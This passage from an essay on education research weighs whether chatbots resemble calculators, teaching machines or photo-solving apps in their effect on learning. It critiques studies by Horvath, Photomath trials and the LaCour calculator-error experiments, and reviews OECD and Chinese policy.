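The claim that calculators did not cause the feared harm is only partly right. The classroom trials found little damage, but most of their students were still learning pencil-and-paper arithmetic. Partly because people were worried, schools kept some exams without calculators, and few let calculators replace written arithmetic from the start. Computing educators were more careful in *Programming Is Hard -- Or at Least It Used to Be* (2022), which cited Hembree and Dessart's favourable review of calculators but said it remained to be seen whether code generators would follow a similar path.

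Lodge, Yang and colleagues (2023) argue in *It's not like a calculator* that calculators are not a suitable model for how students will use generative AI. Teachers interviewed for *More than Model Documentation* (2023) did compare generative AI to calculators, but often could not describe how the curriculum should change in response.

Altman has since said the worry that AI makes children "dumber" is "true for some kids", according to Business Today's *AI can help kids achieve more but overreliance may hurt learning* (2026). He still expects schools to adapt to AI, as he watched them adapt to Google.

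### A century of teaching machines

Jared Cooney Horvath, a neuroscientist who wrote *The Digital Delusion*, a book against classroom technology, draws the opposite lesson. Rogelberg (2026), in *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%*, reports his argument, which also has three parts:

- Students who used Pressey's and Skinner's machines could answer the machine's questions but could not apply the knowledge elsewhere.
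- Psychologists abandoned the machines for that reason.
- Chatbots also let students work alone and lean on a device, so they will fail in the same way.

It is doubtful that teaching machines declined because students failed to transfer what they learned. Skinner did not test his Harvard students on the material, so that trial can't have shown a failure to transfer. Audrey Watters, who wrote a history of the machines, gives other reasons for their decline in The MIT Press Reader's *Can the Classroom Ever Be Automated?*. Pressey was trying to sell his during the Great Depression, Skinner could not convince manufacturers that there was money in it, and the public came to distrust behaviourism. Watters dislikes the machines, so she has little reason to hide evidence that they taught badly. Rogelberg also describes a letter in which Pressey conceded to Skinner that students had mastered only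 the machine, but one inventor's opinion doesn't replace a controlled trial.

Skinner's machine also showed the answer only after the student had written one. Even if it taught badly, we would learn something about drill in small steps but little about students who can get the answer before trying.

Tutoring programs are the modern tools most like the teaching machines, and they do well in Horvath's own figures. His *Written Testimony* to a US Senate committee in January 2026 lists average effects from published meta-analyses, after subtracting from each 0.42 SD, his estimate of what ordinary teaching achieves. The results were −0.13 for educational technology as a whole and +0.10 for tutoring programs, so the original averages were +0.29 and +0.52.

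The subtraction is hard to defend where a study compared a tool with ordinary lessons, because the study's effect size already measures the difference between the two. The same subtraction would change Kraft's median from 0.10 SD to −0.32 SD and make most of the things schools have tried look harmful.

There is better evidence for Horvath's general worry that students do well with a tool and badly without it. This happened to the Turkish students who used GPT Base and to the undergraduates who practised alphabet arithmetic with a calculator. But the ASSISTments students were still ahead a year after they stopped using the program, so it doesn't happen with every tool.

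### What the student still has to do

Both arguments put very different tools in one category. The table compares four of these tools on the features that seem most likely to affect learning.

| | Skinner's machine | Basic calculator | Photo-solving app | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it can do for the student | Mark an answer the student has already written | Arithmetic | Many standard exercises | Most written assignments |
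| Who sets up the problem | The lesson's author | The student | The student, unless the app reads word problems | The chatbot, if asked |
| Who controls access | The school | Teachers, in lessons and exams | Mostly the student | Mostly the student |
| Does it explain? | No | No | It shows steps | It shows steps and answers questions |
| Where errors come from | The lesson's author | Mostly the user | A misread photo or a wrong method | Wrong facts, methods or arithmetic |

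Teachers can allow a calculator where arithmetic is only a side step and forbid it where arithmetic is the lesson. In a 2005 report quoted by The Hechinger Report, the Thomas B. Fordham Foundation, an education think tank, objected to calculators in elementary arithmetic but considered them perfectly sensible in a high-school science class. A similar rule does not work for an ordinary chatbot, because it can do the whole exercise.

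With a calculator, the student still has to decide what to calculate. Henry Kepner, then president of the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, described it as the tool to use "once the student has made the strategic decision". A student who pastes the question into a chatbot doesn't make that decision. In the ALEKS records, students sped up on word problems they could paste but hardly at all on graph problems, which suggests that this difference matters.

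The difference in access is smaller than it first looks. Most American homes soon had a calculator, so teachers never controlled homework completely, and an invigilator can keep a phone out of an exam as easily as a calculator. Companies can help too, as when the makers of the chatbots Yuanbao and Kimi switched off photo recognition during China's college entrance exams in June 2025 (Fortune, 2025). But nobody could do that for a whole school year of homework, and a chatbot can do far more of that homework than a calculator could.

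The main reason to think that AI could do better than the older tools is that it can explain. A calculator can't tell a student why it shows 5, but a chatbot can explain a step three different ways, and most of the Middlebury students who used ChatGPT asked it to explain things. We can't learn from calculators or Skinner's machine what happens when students have such help. Worked solutions and the last hint in a tutoring program are closer precedents, although neither Altman nor Horvath builds his case on them. Students seem to learn more from both kinds of help when they stop to think about the steps.

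### Software that solves the whole exercise

Computer algebra systems fall between calculators and chatbots. They work with symbols as well as numbers, so a student can enter 5x − 4 = 2x + 11 and get x = 5, or enter a function and get its derivative. Upper secondary schools began using these systems and graphic calculators in the 1990s. *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Upper Secondary Mathematics Education* (2025), a Finnish study, likens current concerns about AI to those people had then. It cites research in which students improved when they used graphic calculators in both lessons and exams, but those results don't show how well the students could do without the calculators.

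Christopher Tokpah's 2008 meta-analysis of computer algebra systems found an average benefit of 0.38 SD across 102 effects. This is encouraging, but the average doesn't show what students could do without the software. That matters because nearly all the computation gains in the calculator trials came from tests that allowed calculators.

Students could get complete solutions to many exercises long before ChatGPT. WolframAlpha, a website that answers typed mathematical questions, has been available since 2009, and photo-solving apps removed the need to type the problem in. *A Classification of Artificial Intelligence Systems for Mathematics Education* (2021) describes how the student photographs a problem, one part of the program translates the picture into mathematical notation, and another part solves it. The same design can take spoken commands or the text of a word problem.

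The trials of these apps are small and hard to interpret. *Using Photomath Applications on Student Learning Outcomes in Advanced Calculus Courses* (Dewi and Ahadiyah, 2023) compared 24 Indonesian students who used Photomath, a popular photo-solving app, with 21 who worked by hand. The app users averaged 81 and the others 76.8. The best scores in the two groups were almost the same (87.7 and 88), but the worst were 72.8 with the app and 55 without it. However, the app users had Photomath while they did the scored problems, so the study measures how well people do calculus with the app.

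*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Mathematics Education and Overcome Instructional Challenges* (Hetmanenko and Khoruzha, 2025) reports a study of 100 high-school students in Kyiv. Teachers used Photomath in lessons with half of them. That half's scores rose from 77.6 to 86.9 out of 100, while the other half's stayed at 78. The final gap is about 1.3 standard deviations, which would be a very large effect.

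There are good reasons not to believe Hetmanenko and Khoruzha's result. They don't make clear whether students could use the app on the final test. They describe two groups of 50, but their table lists 100 students in each, and their significance tests imply 200. The comparison group also gained nothing, which is odd because it was still having mathematics lessons.

*Exploring Fraction Comprehension and Interest in Elementary Education Through AI-Powered Personalized Learning* (2026) cites a six-week study by Capinding in which Photomath raised pre-calculus performance by 1.37 SD. This effect is more than 13 times Kraft's median and too large to take at face value. The evidence is therefore weakest for the tools most like a chatbot. The long record that Altman relies on comes almost entirely from calculators that left the student to set up the problem.

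### When the tool is wrong

Early critics of the calculator comparison often pointed to chatbots' errors. *ChatGPT & Mechanical Engineering* (2023) calls reliability one of the key differences between the two tools, because calculators rarely produce incorrect calculations. Chatbots have become much more accurate at school mathematics since then, so this difference has shrunk. Calculators also give wrong answers when people press the wrong key, and people are not very good at noticing.

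In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) had students use an on-screen calculator programmed to give some wrong answers. In the first of three experiments, it added 15 per cent to the answers on two of six problems. In the second, it added 120 per cent, and also got a sign and a decimal wrong. The researchers counted students as suspicious if they retyped the calculation or gave the right answer despite the display.

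| Calculation | Right answer | Answer shown | Calculator users who showed suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 − 1,942 (first experiment) | 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 (first experiment) | 563.83 | 648 | 8 of 109 |
| 1,994 − 1,942 (second experiment) | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 (second experiment) | 563.83 | 1,240 | 16 of 110 |
| −9 × −7 (second experiment) | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 |
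| 0.5 × 0.9 (second experiment) | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 |

Nearly three quarters of the university students who used the calculator for 0.5 × 0.9 showed no sign of doubting its wrong answer, 3.45. In a third experiment, LaCour and colleagues offered students a chance to win a gift card for good performance. These students scored higher on the mathematics questions than those in the earlier experiments, but they were no more suspicious of the calculator.

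Students with better numeracy, meaning a grasp of things like percentages, decimals and probability, were more likely to notice errors in all three experiments, but they were no less likely to use the calculator. Putting the subtraction into a story about a grandmother's age also helped students notice large errors, presumably because they knew that an age of 114 was implausible. Delaying the calculator's answer by four seconds, to encourage students to estimate it first, did not help.

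The experiments can't show that calculators made these students careless, because they had no comparison group that had grown up without them. Most of the students had probably used calculators for years without seeing one malfunction, so it was reasonable to trust them. Some may also have had doubts they didn't mention. Still, the results weaken the idea that people will naturally check a machine's work. A chatbot could make checking harder, because its wrong answers come with a plausible explanation. In the Turkish trial, students seemed to miss the chatbot's arithmetic errors as often as its wrong methods.

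### Skills people may no longer need

One objection is that unaided tests measure the wrong thing, because students may not need some of the skills that chatbots weaken if everyone will always have one. Altman said at Harvard that writing a paper "the old-fashioned way is not going to be the thing", and joked about the idea that mathematical education is over if nobody calculates a sine by hand.

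He has a point about sines. Schools no longer teach most students to look them up in printed tables, and few people miss it. But schools did not drop everything a calculator can do. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023), written by mathematics lecturers, describes how teachers made some exercises too complex for a calculator, wrote others that required one, and kept skills such as multiplying whole numbers in primary school. The lecturers still sometimes want students to work out the sine of the sum of two angles from the general formula, although software has done this easily for decades. They consider generative AI "more disruptive, but not conceptually different".

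LaCour's results suggest which skills are worth keeping for checking answers. People can see that half of something can't be bigger than the whole without knowing long division, but they need to know what a decimal means and roughly how large an answer should be. LaCour and colleagues also asked students to simplify −5.25², this time with a calculator that worked properly. Only 7 of the 120 students in the second experiment got it right. Most squared 5.25 and gave a positive answer because they thought the minus sign was squared too, a mistake that an accurate calculator doesn't correct.

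How much a person needs to know depends on how easy the answer is to check. A student who gets x = 5 for 5x − 4 = 2x + 11 can put 5 back into the equation and find that both sides equal 21, which takes less skill than solving it. Checking that a chatbot has set up a word problem correctly takes nearly as much understanding as setting it up yourself, and there is no quick way to tell whether an essay on the causes of a war leaves out the most important one. The argument that students can stop learning a skill is therefore strongest for routine calculation and weakest for the work that only chatbots can take over.

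It is also uncertain whether people can learn to judge answers without first practising how to produce them. Numerate students noticed more errors, but the researchers did not randomly assign numeracy, and none of the experiments taught anyone to check answers.

*Calculators as a case study for GenAI adoption in education* proposes that students should get the tool only after they have the skill. Horvath agrees, arguing that the tools experts use to save effort are the wrong ones for becoming an expert. For calculators, the rule means waiting until children are fluent in arithmetic, around the end of elementary school. But students are still learning to summarise texts and write essays well into university, so applying the rule strictly would keep general chatbots out of much of their education.

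### Official advice

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, recommends a less strict version of this rule. *Digital Education Outlook 2026* (OECD, 2026) advises schools to develop students' knowledge and skills first without generative AI, then with AI tools built for education, and only then with general-purpose chatbots. It warns that students using general-purpose tools often produce better work, but that this advantage disappears, and sometimes reverses, in exams taken without them.

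That warning fits the trials reasonably well. But the OECD is too confident when it says that educational tools tend to produce sustained improvements. Trials of these tools had mixed results, and most tested students within days, so they provide little evidence that gains last.

In December 2021, China's education ministry suspended apps that let students photograph a homework question and search for the answer. According to Sixth Tone, the ministry argued that students who relied on them "skip their own thinking process". TechNode (2021) adds that the ministry thought the apps could make students lazy, and that a student had been caught using one during that year's college entrance exam. The suspension was stricter than the OECD's position on AI, which would let students use it once they have some grounding, because it applied whatever students already knew.

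The decision came before ChatGPT, so it doesn't show what the ministry thinks of chatbots now. Such a ban is hard to maintain, because generative AI can answer a photographed question as well as any of the suspended apps. By June 2025, about 80 per cent of the students in the Chinese county study had used it.
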